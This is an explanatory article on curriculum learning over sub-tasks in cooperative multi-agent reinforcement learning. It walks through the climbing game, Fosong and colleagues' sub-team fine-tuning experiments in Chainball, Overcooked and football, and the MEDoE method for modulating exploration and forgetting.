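# Curriculum learning over sub-tasks in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and automatic task decomposition

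## Why teams are hard to train, and what a curriculum is

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, by trial and error, to maximise a shared reward. The agents might be search-and-rescue robots, traffic lights at neighbouring junctions or players on a simulated football team. Teams that start untrained on a hard task often learn very little. One remedy is a sub-task curriculum, in which the agents practise simpler tasks, often in smaller groups, before training together on the full task, or target task. A human expert picks the simpler tasks in most such curricula, and much of the research is on automating that choice.

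### Learning from a reward, alone and in a team

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step it observes something about the state of the environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards over one attempt at the task (an episode). Training changes the policy to raise the average return. Value-based methods estimate the return that will follow each available action, which is called the action's Q-value. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more probable. Many of them train a second neural network, the critic, to estimate what return to expect. With both kinds of method, the agent can learn from good behaviour only after it happens to try it, so learning is slow when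 the reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only at rare events such as a win.

The usual formal model of the cooperative case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these components:

- a set of agents;
- a set of states, with probabilities for where an episode starts;
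- a set of actions for each agent (one action from every agent at the same time step makes a joint action);
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the joint action;
- a single reward function, which turns the state and the joint action into a number for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function that gives the probability of what the agents observe;
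- a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode, or a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Each local policy maps its agent's own history of observations and actions to the agent's next action. Agents don't see the full state and can't use their teammates' observations.

That restriction applies when the agents act, but it need not apply during training, which usually happens in a simulator where all the information is available. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the training algorithm may use the true state and every agent's actions, as long as each finished policy needs only its own agent's observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach to cooperative learning, and as a design principle more than a single algorithm.

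The usual baselines are independent PPO (IPPO), multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) and QMIX. The first two build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one passes a set limit, moving it further does not improve the objective. IPPO gives each agent a critic that uses only that agent's history, while MAPPO's critic uses the joint information. According to Amato, the two typically perform about equally well on the standard benchmarks, so a better-informed critic does not help much there. QMIX is a value-based method in which each agent has its own Q-values and a mixing network combines them into one estimate for the team. The network is constrained so that raising an agent's value never lowers the team's. As a result, when each agent picks its own highest-valued action,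 the joint action has the highest team estimate.

### Four difficulties

Training from scratch means putting untrained agents straight into the target task. *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition* (Fosong, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists four difficulties with this approach, all of which tend to get worse as the team grows.

The plainest reason teams are hard to train is the number of joint actions. If each of *n* agents has *k* actions, the team has *k* to the power *n* joint actions. Four agents with four actions each have 256, and ten such agents have more than a million. If a task gives a reward only when the four agents choose one particular joint action five steps in a row, random play succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Partial observability adds to the difficulty, because a policy has to prescribe an action for every history an agent might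 have. For four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, over ten steps, Amato counts about 10 to the power 23.5 million deterministic joint policies. This count describes the worst case rather than typical training, since no practical method searches the policies one by one, but it does explain the appeal of smaller groups, such as a pair from the four-agent team, which has 16 joint actions.

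Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions earned the shared reward. When the team scores, every agent receives the same reward, whether it made the decisive pass or stood still, and a good move goes unrewarded if a teammate blunders at the same moment. The COMA algorithm (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) estimates how much each agent's choice added. It takes the critic's value for the team's joint action and subtracts the average value over all the actions that agent could have taken, weighted by the agent's own probabilities of taking them, with its teammates' actions held fixed. The estimate is only as good as the critic, which has to learn the values of joint actions from the same scarce experience. Amato notes that newer methods tend to outperform COMA.

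Training is also non-stationary, because each agent's environment includes teammates whose behaviour changes as they learn. An agent that ignores this and learns independently in effect estimates the value of its actions against the average behaviour of its teammates so far. It would face an ordinary single-agent problem if they stopped learning, but while they continue, its estimates go out of date. Q-learning, the standard value-based method, provably converges under mild conditions for a single agent that sees the full state. Amato knows of no multi-agent algorithm that is guaranteed to reach the global optimum under partial observability.

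A direct way to reduce non-stationarity is to let fewer agents learn at once. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), two agents first learn to collect pellets together. More agents then join one at a time, each learning from scratch while the earlier agents' policies stay fixed. Each newcomer therefore has stable partners, but they cannot adapt to it.

### The climbing game

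A team's learning can also stabilize on the wrong behavior. Claus and Boutilier (1998) showed this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* with a game small enough to follow by hand. Researchers still test new algorithms on it, for example in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) and *QSIM* (2026). Agents A and B simultaneously choose one of three actions each, and both receive the payoff in the table. The last column gives A's average payoff if B chooses at random.

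| | b0 | b1 | b2 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

The best joint action is (a0, b0), which gives a reward of 11. At the start of training, however, B chooses more or less at random, and against a random partner a0 averages −6.3 while a2 never gives a negative reward. Similarly, B's averages for b0, b1 and b2 are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so b2 looks best. Both agents therefore begin with the safe actions, a2 and b2, and receive 5.

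From there the learners improve their reward but settle on a suboptimal pair of actions. With A on a2, B finds that b1 yields 6 and switches. With B on b1, A finds that a1 yields 7 and switches too. They then stay at (a1, b1). If A alone tries a0, or B alone tries b0, the team gets −30. Only a simultaneous switch would yield 11, and this becomes less likely as exploration fades during training. If B divided its choices between b0 and b1, A would do better with a0 only once B played b0 more than about 77 per cent of the time.

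In game theory, a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Both (a0, b0) and (a1, b1) are Nash equilibria. When agents share a reward, an equilibrium is Pareto-dominated if another joint policy gives the team a higher reward, as is the case for (a1, b1).

In relative overgeneralisation, as *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) describes it, an agent prefers an inferior action because it judges each action by how well it does alongside arbitrary actions of its teammates. The paper's example is a hunt in which two predators must grab the prey at the same moment. The team earns *r* if both grab and loses *p* if only one does. If the partner grabs with probability *q*, grabbing earns *qr* − (1 − *q*)*p* on average, which is positive only when *q* exceeds *p*/(*r* + *p*). With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, the partner must grab more than one time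 in six. With a penalty of 30, it must grab more than three times in four, which an untrained partner will not do.

Modern algorithms have the same problem. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace the failures of QMIX and MAPPO to early training, when policies are close to random and each update towards the safe action makes the risky one look worse to the partner too. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through the climbing game and finds that a centralised critic, like MAPPO's, gives each agent the same expected policy update as separate critics would. Even if the critic has learned that (a0, b0) gives a reward of 11, A's update still averages over B's current policy. QMIX is also limited by its mixing constraint, which prevents an agent's ranking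 of its actions from changing with a teammate's action, even though whether a0 is better than a1 depends on B's choice.

Some methods address this problem without a curriculum. One is optimism, in which an agent gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones, since a bad one may be a teammate's mistake. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an optimistic version of MAPPO reaches the best joint action in the climbing game, while the version without optimism does not. In Christianos and colleagues' method, each agent assumes that its teammates will choose the actions that best suit its own. This method finds the best equilibrium in all 21 of the two-by-two games they tried and in three larger ones. However, Amato warns that a strongly optimistic learner cannot tell a teammate's mistake from bad luck in the environment, and the computation in Christianos and colleagues' basic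 method grows exponentially with the number of agents. A curriculum can keep the learning rule the same and change the agents' experience instead, for instance by starting with small penalties, as CURO does.

### What a curriculum consists of

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines curriculum learning as a method for optimising the order in which an agent gathers experience, to improve its performance or training speed on one or more final tasks. The paper divides the method into three parts. Task generation makes the intermediate tasks, sequencing puts them in order, and transfer learning carries what the agent learned in one task into the next.

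Their example is Quick Chess, a set of games that leads children up to chess. The first game has only pawns, on a five-by-five board. The second adds the king and the aim of keeping it alive. Later games add pieces and enlarge the board. Someone had to design these games and put them in order, and the sequence works only if children still know how pawns move when the king is added. The simplest way to transfer what a neural network has learned is to start training on the next task with the weights from the last one. When the next task is the target task, this further training is called fine-tuning.

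In Narvekar and colleagues' general definition, a curriculum is a directed graph of tasks without cycles, so tasks need not form a single sequence and one task may build on several others. This suits teams because attackers and defenders can do separate drills, in either order, before they meet in a full football match. Practice on a poorly chosen task can cause negative transfer, where the agent does worse on the next task than it would have with no practice at all.

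With a team, the designer has to decide how to divide the work as well as how to simplify it. Suppose two robots must bring a crate out of a locked room. The designer can divide the task across agents, so that one robot practises unlocking the door while the other practises lifting the crate. The designer can also divide it across time, so that both robots practise getting the door open, then practise carrying the crate through a door that is already open. Task decomposition means dividing a task in either of these ways, or in a mixture of the two. A sub-team is the group of agents that trains together on one of the resulting sub-tasks.

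A sub-task is a task with its own starting states and reward, so agents can train on it separately. A subgoal is a state or observation within the target task, such as the door standing open, and an agent gets an extra reward for reaching it. The extra reward is intrinsic if it comes from the learning method rather than the task. A role is a learned pattern of behaviour, such as guarding the door, that one or more agents follow for a time, and it may emerge without anyone defining a task for it. An algorithm that automatically finds subgoals or roles therefore may not produce anything that a smaller group could train on separately.

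Whether a curriculum beats training from scratch depends partly on whether the time spent on earlier tasks is counted. Narvekar and colleagues call it weak transfer when that time is ignored and strong transfer when it is included. A learning curve that counts time only from the start of the target task can make a curriculum look much faster than it was. The comparison also depends on how performance is measured, since a team may start well on the target task and still end up no better than one trained from scratch.

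The work of designing a curriculum is harder to measure. Narvekar and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much time, effort and prior knowledge had gone into curricula made by people. They add that automated methods also typically need some prior knowledge of the candidate tasks. At the time of their survey, most work on automation dealt with sequencing tasks, and very little dealt with generating them.

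## Training sub-teams first: the basic procedure

The simplest way to use sub-tasks with a team is to train each sub-team on its own sub-task, then put the agents together and continue training them on the target task. Fosong and colleagues tested this basic procedure before trying to improve on it. Their running example is five-a-side football. Two attackers do drills where they can learn to shoot on target and avoid tackles, while two defenders and a goalkeeper do drills where they can learn to block and tackle. All five then play full matches to learn what the drills don't teach. For example, a defender who has trained only with other defenders has had no reason to learn to pass to an attacker.

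Fosong, Rahman and colleagues had set out the problem two years earlier in *Few-Shot Teamwork* (2022), a short paper without experiments. Teams first train separately on their own tasks (the source stage), and the merged team then gets a limited number of steps to practise a new, related task (the adjustment stage). The paper gives two reasons to study this. First, training on the separate tasks might serve as a curriculum that reduces the training needed to learn a hard task. Second, it bears on ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with teammates one has never met, as when attackers and defenders from different football academies form a team. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022), an overview of the same research group's work, presents few-shot teamwork mainly as a problem of ad hoc teamwork and mentions faster training as a further use.

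In ad hoc teamwork, the earlier training can be as long as you like, but the new team should adjust quickly, perhaps within tens or hundreds of steps. In a curriculum, the adjustment may take millions of steps, provided that the drills and adjustment together take far fewer steps than training from scratch. The later experiments all concern the curriculum.

Either way, the sub-tasks have to resemble parts of the target task. The 2022 paper assumes that in some part of the target task, some agents act under the best joint policy as they would under the best policy for their sub-task. For example, when the ball is near the team's own goal, a good defender in a match behaves like a good defender in a drill. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since no transfer method can help on average across arbitrary pairs of tasks.

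### Merging the sub-teams

In the 2024 experiments, each sub-team trains on its sub-task with IPPO until its performance levels off. The agents do not share network weights, so each attacker and defender finishes with its own policy and its own critic, which estimates the agent's value function.

Each agent in the full team then starts with a copy of the final policy and critic of one sub-team agent. Reusing these networks requires inputs of the same size, but agents may have less to observe in a sub-task than in the full task, so Fosong and colleagues fill the missing observations with zeros.

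The full team then trains on the target task, again with IPPO. It may be able to skip the early stage of random search, because the attackers can already score and the defenders can already win the ball. The drills also reduce non-stationarity and make credit assignment easier, because fewer agents learn at once, but both difficulties return when the sub-teams merge. The copied critics also need to adjust, since they were trained to predict returns in a drill.

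*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) gives some indication of how much a merged team could lose by skipping this last stage. The paper uses a game between teams whose members belong to five classes, such as Mage and Priest. It took the best team and replaced one member at a time with an agent of the same class that another algorithm had trained. In 24 of 25 cases the team did worse, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game, and four of the replacements made it lose more games than it won. These replacements had already trained on the whole game, whereas agents trained on separate sub-tasks have to get used to the task as well as to each other.

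### The definition, and what counts as training

Fosong and colleagues define a sub-task curriculum C as a tuple ⟨T, {C_sub}, A, L⟩ with these parts:

- T is the task at this point in the curriculum, described as a Dec-POMDP;
- {C_sub} is a set of sub-task curricula that come before it, which may be empty;
- A is a function that picks which agents from those earlier curricula make up the team for T;
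- L is the learning algorithm, including its settings and the rule for when to stop.

The definition is recursive, because each member of {C_sub} is itself a sub-task curriculum with the same four parts. The recursion ends at a task whose set is empty, which is trained from scratch. For football, T is the five-a-side match and {C_sub} has two members, one for attack drills and one for defence drills, each with an empty set of its own. A designer could add another level by putting separate shooting and passing exercises before the attack drills. However, all the curricula in the experiments have a single level of sub-tasks, and Fosong and colleagues took the choice of sub-tasks as given rather than trying to optimise it.

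The cost follows the same recursion. If N(C) is the number of time steps spent training on the task T itself, the total is

Total(C) = N(C) + Σ Total(C′),

where the sum runs over every curriculum C′ in {C_sub}. Suppose the attack drills take 20 million steps, the defence drills 30 million and the fine-tuning 40 million. The total is 90 million, and 5 million steps of shooting practice before the attack drills would make it 95 million. The stated aim is to reach a chosen level of performance in the target task with the smallest total. (The formal version of the objective in the paper minimises N(C), the steps in the target task alone. This looks like a slip, as the text and the learning curves both count everything.)

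Suppose a team needs 80 million steps to learn the target task from scratch. The curriculum above reaches the same level after 40 million steps on the target task, but it uses 90 million in total once the sub-tasks are included. If only target-task steps were counted, a designer could make the curriculum look even faster by lengthening the sub-task training. Fosong and colleagues avoid this by shifting the curriculum's learning curve to the right by the number of steps spent on the sub-tasks. Narvekar and colleagues mention the alternative of freezing the policy at intervals during the earlier training and plotting how well it does on the target task.

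Shifting the curve is a strict way to count sub-team training in some respects. A step with two agents counts as much as a step with four, although fewer networks learn from it. The full training of each sub-team is also counted for every merged team that uses it. The code released by Fosong, Rahman and colleagues stores trained agents in an "agent zoo", and new experiments can load them by name, so someone with several target tasks might need to train on a drill only once. Narvekar and colleagues accept ignoring the earlier training entirely when the intermediate tasks require little training compared with the target task.

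This count understates the effort in one respect, because it leaves out the work of designing the sub-tasks. Narvekar and colleagues find that this omission is usual when a person designed the tasks.

### Chainball

Fosong and colleagues designed Chainball to have the structure of the football example but need little compute. Play moves along a line of 11 states, with the opponents' goal beyond state 11 and the team's own goal beyond state 1. At each step, four agents each choose one of four actions, and their joint action determines the probability that play moves forward one state. Otherwise, play moves back, with each extra state of retreat two-thirds as likely as the one before. The team gets +1 for scoring, −1 for conceding, and no other reward. Play restarts from state 6 after a goal, and an episode lasts 90 steps.

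Fosong, Rahman and colleagues (2023) give the game's probabilities in *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks using a Sub-task Curriculum*, a longer version of the same work. For each of the 256 joint actions in every state, the designers randomly drew a probability of moving forward between 0 and 0.5. They then raised the probability of one joint action per state to 0.8. Going straight from state 6 to a goal takes six forward moves in a row. A team that acts at random moves forward about a quarter of the time, so it does this once in a few thousand attempts. A team that always finds the best joint action does so in about one in four attempts, since 0.8 to the power 6 is 0.26.

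Each sub-task has two agents, so it has only 16 joint actions per state. A pair that tries actions at random will choose the best joint action once in 16 tries on average, compared with once in 256 for the full team. The attack drill ends if play drops below state 7, and the defence drill ends if play goes above state 5.

The designers made the best actions in the attack drill identical to the attackers' part of the best joint action in states 8 to 11 of the full game, and did the same for the defenders in states 1 to 4. After the merger, the attackers have therefore already learned their part in state 10, but the defenders have never been there and must find theirs among 16 possibilities. If the attackers keep using the actions they learned, the team has to search only 16 joint actions instead of 256. No agent has practiced in state 6, so all 256 remain. In states 5 and 7, the actions learned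 in the drills are wrong. The designers compensated by letting only two of the four agents affect the outcome in each of these states, so that 16 of the 256 joint actions are equally good.

All this makes Chainball a favourable test. Its designers guaranteed that in eight of the 11 states the best action in practice is also the best action in the match, a guarantee that real drills lack. They also used the same table of probabilities in every run, so the results come from one randomly generated game.

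### Overcooked and football

Overcooked is a cooking game on a grid, and this version has two agents on opposite sides of a counter. The recipe has five steps:

1. The agent on the right passes a tomato over the counter.
2. The agent on the left chops it.
3. The agent on the left puts the chopped tomato on a plate.
4. The agent on the left passes the plate back.
5. The agent on the right delivers it to a serving point.

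The team earns 0.267 for chopping, 0.267 for plating and 0.476 for delivery, but nothing for the two passes. An episode ends when the dish is served or after 100 steps.

The sub-tasks leave out passing the tomato between agents. In one, the tomato starts on the central counter, within reach of the agent that will chop and plate it. In the other, the plated tomato starts there, ready for delivery. After the merger, each agent has a skill that it can't use until its partner does something that neither sub-task covered. With seven actions each, the two agents have only 49 joint actions, so the task is hard mostly because of the long unrewarded stretch at the start. The agent on the right has to fetch the tomato and leave it on the counter, and its partner has to pick it up and chop it, before either receives any reward.

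The football environment runs on VMAS, an open-source two-dimensional physics simulator. *VMAS* (2022) reports running up to 30,000 parallel simulations in under ten seconds on one graphics processor. Players can only push themselves in one of four directions, and must learn to dribble, pass and position themselves using these moves. The team gets +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one, and an episode ends at the first goal or after 1,024 steps. The curriculum follows the attack and defence drills described above, but without the goalkeeper.

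The opponents in football follow hand-written rules that come with the simulator, and they don't learn. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) describes how such an opponent works in a later setup. The player with the ball follows a dribbling routine, while each of the others samples random positions on the pitch, scores them by criteria such as closeness to the ball and distance from teammates, and heads for a better position if it finds one. Added noise makes the opponent weaker. A fixed opponent keeps the task itself stationary, but a team may learn to beat these particular rules rather than to play football well.

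### Results

For each sub-task, Fosong and colleagues trained four sub-teams from different random seeds. Every attacking sub-team can join every defending one, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 full teams. They fine-tuned each full team once in Overcooked and football, and three times in Chainball (48 runs). The baselines trained from scratch were IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX, mostly with 16 runs each, though QMIX had eight in football.

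| Environment | Steps plotted | Plain fine-tuning compared with training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Chainball | 1 million | Higher final return than all three baselines, but short of the maximum of 1.0 |
| Overcooked | 16 million | Better than IPPO and MAPPO, which learned nothing in any run; worse than QMIX |
| VMAS Football | 140 million | Solved the task in many fewer steps than the baselines |

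These comparisons include the steps spent on the sub-tasks. The football result is the most encouraging, because football is the most complex of the environments and nobody designed the game to suit the drills. But Fosong and colleagues tuned the curriculum's settings on the attack drills, while they lacked the resources to tune QMIX for football and used settings that seemed reasonable from experience.

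IPPO is the most informative baseline because the fine-tuned teams use the same algorithm and settings and differ only in their starting point. Training on sub-tasks first helped in all three environments. However, the settings came from a search on one of the sub-tasks, and they may not suit a team learning the full task from scratch. The comparison with QMIX is harder to interpret because both the curriculum and the learning algorithm differ. In Overcooked, changing the algorithm helped more than adding a curriculum, and no experiment combined the two.

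The runs also provide slightly less evidence than the same number of independent runs would, because each sub-team appears in four of the 16 teams. One unusually good pair of attackers therefore raises four results, but the confidence intervals treat the runs as independent.

Plain fine-tuning did worse in an earlier version of the study, which Fosong and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2023. In that version, it did about as well as IPPO from scratch in Chainball and significantly worse in Overcooked. The later experiments make 16 passes over each batch of experience in these two environments instead of two, use higher learning rates, and keep one Chainball table instead of drawing a new one for each seed. It's hard to know which of these changes mattered. But fine-tuning went from hurting to helping in Overcooked with the same drills and the same basic algorithm, so I would not read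 much into the exact ranking in any one environment.

In both versions, sub-teams that do well on their sub-tasks do not necessarily form a good team. Fosong and colleagues attribute the shortfall in Chainball to badly coordinated exploration and the one in Overcooked to the forgetting of useful skills. They designed MEDoE, a modified form of fine-tuning, to counter both problems.

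## What goes wrong when sub-teams are merged, and the remedies

Two well-trained sub-teams can form a poor full team because the agents never find the right joint action, or because they lose skills they already had. Fosong and colleagues found evidence of both problems. Their remedy, MEDoE, makes each agent explore less and stay closer to its old policy in situations that resemble its sub-task.

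### Settling on an inferior joint action

Chainball suits this diagnosis because the best joint action in every state is known. Fosong and colleagues took the 48 teams that plain fine-tuning had produced and compared each team's most likely joint action in each of the 11 states with the best one. Where the two differed, they checked whether the team was in a Pareto-dominated Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, as with the pair of actions worth 7 in the climbing game, no agent can improve the result by switching alone, although a better joint action exists.

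| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an inferior joint action (%) | 90 | 63 | 54 | 38 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 23 | 54 |
| Share of those that were equilibria (%) | 7 | 3 | 38 | 27 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 50 | 91 | 58 |

In state 11, in front of the opponents' goal, 54 per cent of the runs (26 of 48) ended with an inferior joint action, and 58 per cent of these inferior actions were Pareto-dominated equilibria. In state 10, only 23 per cent of the runs ended with one, but 91 per cent of these were equilibria. Including near-equilibria, where no agent could gain more than 0.05 by switching, raises the share in state 11 to 81 per cent.

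Some inferior joint actions would be equilibria by chance. With four agents and three alternatives each, a team can reach 12 other joint actions by changing one agent's action. An inferior joint action is an equilibrium if it gives a higher probability of moving forward than all 12. The designers drew these probabilities at random, so about 7 per cent of the inferior joint actions should be equilibria. The shares in states 1 and 2 are no higher than that, so those teams had probably learned little there, which fits Fosong and colleagues' remark that play seldom reaches the lower states. The shares in states 10 and 11 are far higher, which suggests that those teams improved until no change by a single agent helped and then stopped changing.

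The attackers' drills did not prevent this because the defenders are new to state 11. While the defenders choose at random, they complete the best joint action only once in 16 tries. During this period, play moves forward about 28 per cent of the time when both attackers play their correct actions, compared with an average of 25 per cent when an attacker plays a wrong one. That gap is about as large as the chance differences between the actions' averages, so a wrong action can easily look better. An attacker that learns from these results may give up the correct action before the defenders have found theirs.

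Fosong and colleagues call the underlying problem miscoordinated exploration. Each agent tries out actions independently, so its teammates' behaviour rarely stays the same long enough for it to learn the value of its own actions. If each of four agents departs from its intended action one time in five, all four take their intended actions together only 41 per cent of the time.

The table records only the teams' final results, so it can't show by itself that exploration was the cause. It does show that practising a state in a drill was neither necessary nor sufficient for getting it right. No drill covered state 6, yet all 48 teams got it right, presumably because play restarts there after every goal.

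### Losing skills while no reward arrives

In Overcooked the main problem is forgetting, which can set in during the long unrewarded stretch before the agents learn to pass the tomato.

During this time, training continues to change both policies. IPPO, like many policy gradient methods, includes an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random so that it doesn't settle on a habit too early. The task's rewards normally outweigh this bonus, but when no reward arrives, the bonus is the only steady influence on the policy and moves it towards choosing all seven actions equally often. Fosong and colleagues suspected that this gradually erases the chopping, plating and delivery skills before the agents can use them.

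To test whether skills were being lost, the researchers interrupted fine-tuning at intervals and put the agents back into their original sub-tasks. Performance there fell as fine-tuning went on. This shows that the agents forget, but not that the entropy bonus is the cause, since updates that change a network's behaviour in one situation can also disturb its behaviour in others.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studied that kind of interference in single agents. It divides a task's states into close ones, which the agent meets straight away, and far ones, which it reaches only after mastering the close ones. An agent that starts out competent only in the far states can lose that competence while it learns to reach them. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object,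 pull out a peg and push an object round a wall, all in a single episode. The arm could already do the last two, but plain fine-tuning still did no better than training from scratch.

Rehearsal worked best. Wołczyk and colleagues stored states from the earlier training and penalised the new policy for acting differently in them, and the arm then completed all four stages 80 per cent of the time. A similar penalty applied only to the states that the arm was currently visiting failed completely. It held the arm to its old behaviour in the early stages, where that behaviour was wrong, and did not preserve its skills in the later stages, which it was not yet reaching. The merged Overcooked team faces much the same problem, since its skills belong to the later steps of the recipe.

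### How MEDoE decides who is an expert

MEDoE stands for "Modulating Exploration and Training via Domain of Expertise". An agent's domain of expertise is the set of observations in the target task for which its policy is already close to optimal. Formally, Fosong and colleagues count an observation *o* as part of it if some optimal policy π* for that agent satisfies

KL(π(·|*o*) ‖ π*(·|*o*)) < τ,

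where π is the agent's present policy, τ is a threshold and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are identical.

Nobody can check the definition during training, because it depends on the optimal policy, which the team is still trying to find. MEDoE therefore uses familiarity as a stand-in. Each agent has a classifier, a small neural network trained on observations saved from the sub-tasks. Observations from the agent's own sub-task are positive examples, and those of agents from other sub-tasks are negative ones. Given an observation from the target task, the classifier outputs a number *D* between 0 and 1, which is near 1 when the situation looks like the agent's own sub-task. In football, a defender's classifier might learn to output high values when the ball is near the defender's own goal.

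This needs no further knowledge from the designer, but an agent doesn't always handle familiar situations well. State 7 of Chainball occurs in the attack drill, so an attacker's classifier should rate it as familiar, yet the game's designers made the action learned there wrong for the full game. MEDoE also does not update the classifier during fine-tuning, so such an error would remain.

### What the classifier controls

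At every time step, *D* sets three quantities for each agent:

- action temperature: *T* = *T*_base × β_T^(1 − *D*);
- weight of the entropy bonus: α = α_base × β_α^(1 − *D*);
- weight of the penalty for leaving the old policy: κ = κ_base × β_κ^*D*.

The temperature *T* controls how random the agent's choices are. The policy network gives every action a score, MEDoE divides the scores by *T*, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. A higher temperature makes these probabilities more equal, so the agent picks the top-scoring action less often.

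In the published settings, *T*_base is 0.5 and β_T is 4, so an expert (*D* = 1) acts at a temperature of 0.5 × 4⁰ = 0.5 and a non-expert (*D* = 0) at 0.5 × 4¹ = 2. Suppose an agent with four actions would, at a temperature of 1, choose its most likely action 90 per cent of the time and the other three equally often. It would choose that action more than 99 per cent of the time as an expert and about 63 per cent as a non-expert. A defender searching for its action in state 11 therefore works with two nearly predictable attackers.

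A non-expert gathers experience with a more random policy than it uses in evaluation, when agents act at the base temperature. MEDoE corrects for this by weighting each update by the probability of the chosen action at the base temperature, divided by its probability at the temperature used to collect the experience.

The penalty comes from earlier work on behaviour priors. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) subtracts from the reward at each step the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a reference policy, called the prior. The agent can depart from the prior, but only where doing so earns enough to cover the cost. MEDoE uses a frozen copy of the agent's own sub-task policy as the prior. The loss that each agent's policy minimises is

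*w* × (PPO loss) − α × (entropy) + κ × KL(current policy ‖ frozen sub-task policy),

where *w* is the correction for temperature.

The boost factors β_α and β_κ are both 36, and the base values are one-sixth of the ordinary coefficients. An agent whose classifier is undecided therefore trains with the ordinary coefficients.

| | Expert (*D* = 1) | Undecided (*D* = 0.5) | Non-expert (*D* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
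| Temperature | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy weight | 0.0013 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| Penalty weight | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0008 |

These weights matter most when the task gives no reward, because only the entropy bonus and the penalty are then left. These two terms balance when each action's probability is proportional to its old probability raised to the power κ/(κ + α). Suppose an agent finishes training on its sub-task choosing the right action 94 per cent of the time and each of the other six 1 per cent. With an entropy bonus and no prior, it would eventually choose the right action only 14 per cent of the time. A prior with the ordinary weights would keep that figure at about 49 per cent. The expert weights would keep it at 93 per cent and the non-expert weights at 15 per cent, so an agent in unfamiliar states loses almost all of its learned preference for the right action. MEDoE does this on purpose,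 because habits learned in a sub-task can hinder the agent where that sub-task doesn't apply.

### The coverage condition

Fosong and colleagues expect MEDoE to work only if the agents' domains of expertise together cover nearly the whole state space of the target task, meaning that in almost every state at least one agent's sub-task policy is already optimal. In a state where no agent is an expert, all the agents raise their temperatures at once, and the team searches at random again.

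Chainball meets the condition in eight of its 11 states by design. Overcooked meets it less well, because neither sub-task taught the opening pass. The condition therefore seems to be a guide rather than a strict requirement, at least when the part of the task that no sub-task covers is short.

A designer can't easily verify this condition in advance without knowing the optimal policy for the target task, or at least being confident that good behaviour in a drill is also good in the corresponding part of the match. The condition also concerns the old policies, whereas the classifiers only recognise situations. If the drills cover every part of the pitch but teach bad habits, the classifiers will still detect an expert everywhere.

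### What MEDoE improved

In both Chainball and Overcooked, MEDoE reached higher returns than plain fine-tuning. It also solved the task in many fewer steps than any baseline, even counting the steps spent on sub-tasks. The baselines included QMIX, which had beaten plain fine-tuning in Overcooked. Fosong and colleagues used the same boost factors in every environment, so the gains do not come from tuning these factors for each one.

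They also tested whether the behaviour prior alone was enough by adding it to plain fine-tuning without the classifier. It helped, but MEDoE did better, most clearly in Overcooked. When they repeated the test that put agents back in their sub-tasks, the prior alone slowed the forgetting. With MEDoE, performance on the sub-tasks fell sharply at the start of fine-tuning and then quickly recovered.

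That initial fall is what one would expect from Wołczyk and colleagues' results. MEDoE's penalty acts only in states that the team is currently visiting, so it can't protect the chopping skill before the tomato arrives. But once the agent is back in a familiar situation, the frozen policy pulls it towards its old behaviour. Rehearsing stored sub-task observations might prevent the fall altogether. MEDoE already keeps such observations to train its classifiers, but Fosong and colleagues did not use them for rehearsal.

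An ablation study switched MEDoE's three adjustments on and off in different combinations to find out which mattered. In Chainball each one contributed, and adjusting the temperature seemed important for the highest returns. In Overcooked the entropy bonus and the penalty were crucial, while temperature had no consistent effect. This fits the diagnosis that the main difficulty is coordination in Chainball and forgetting in Overcooked. However, the ablation curves have no error bars, so small differences between combinations mean little.

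In football, MEDoE brought no improvement over plain fine-tuning, and adjusting the temperature made performance worse. Fosong and colleagues suggest that players need to explore by trying extended movements, whereas a higher temperature adds fresh randomness at every step. An agent that picks its intended direction 63 per cent of the time will keep to it for ten steps in a row only about once in 100 attempts, so it keeps changing direction instead of running at the goal.

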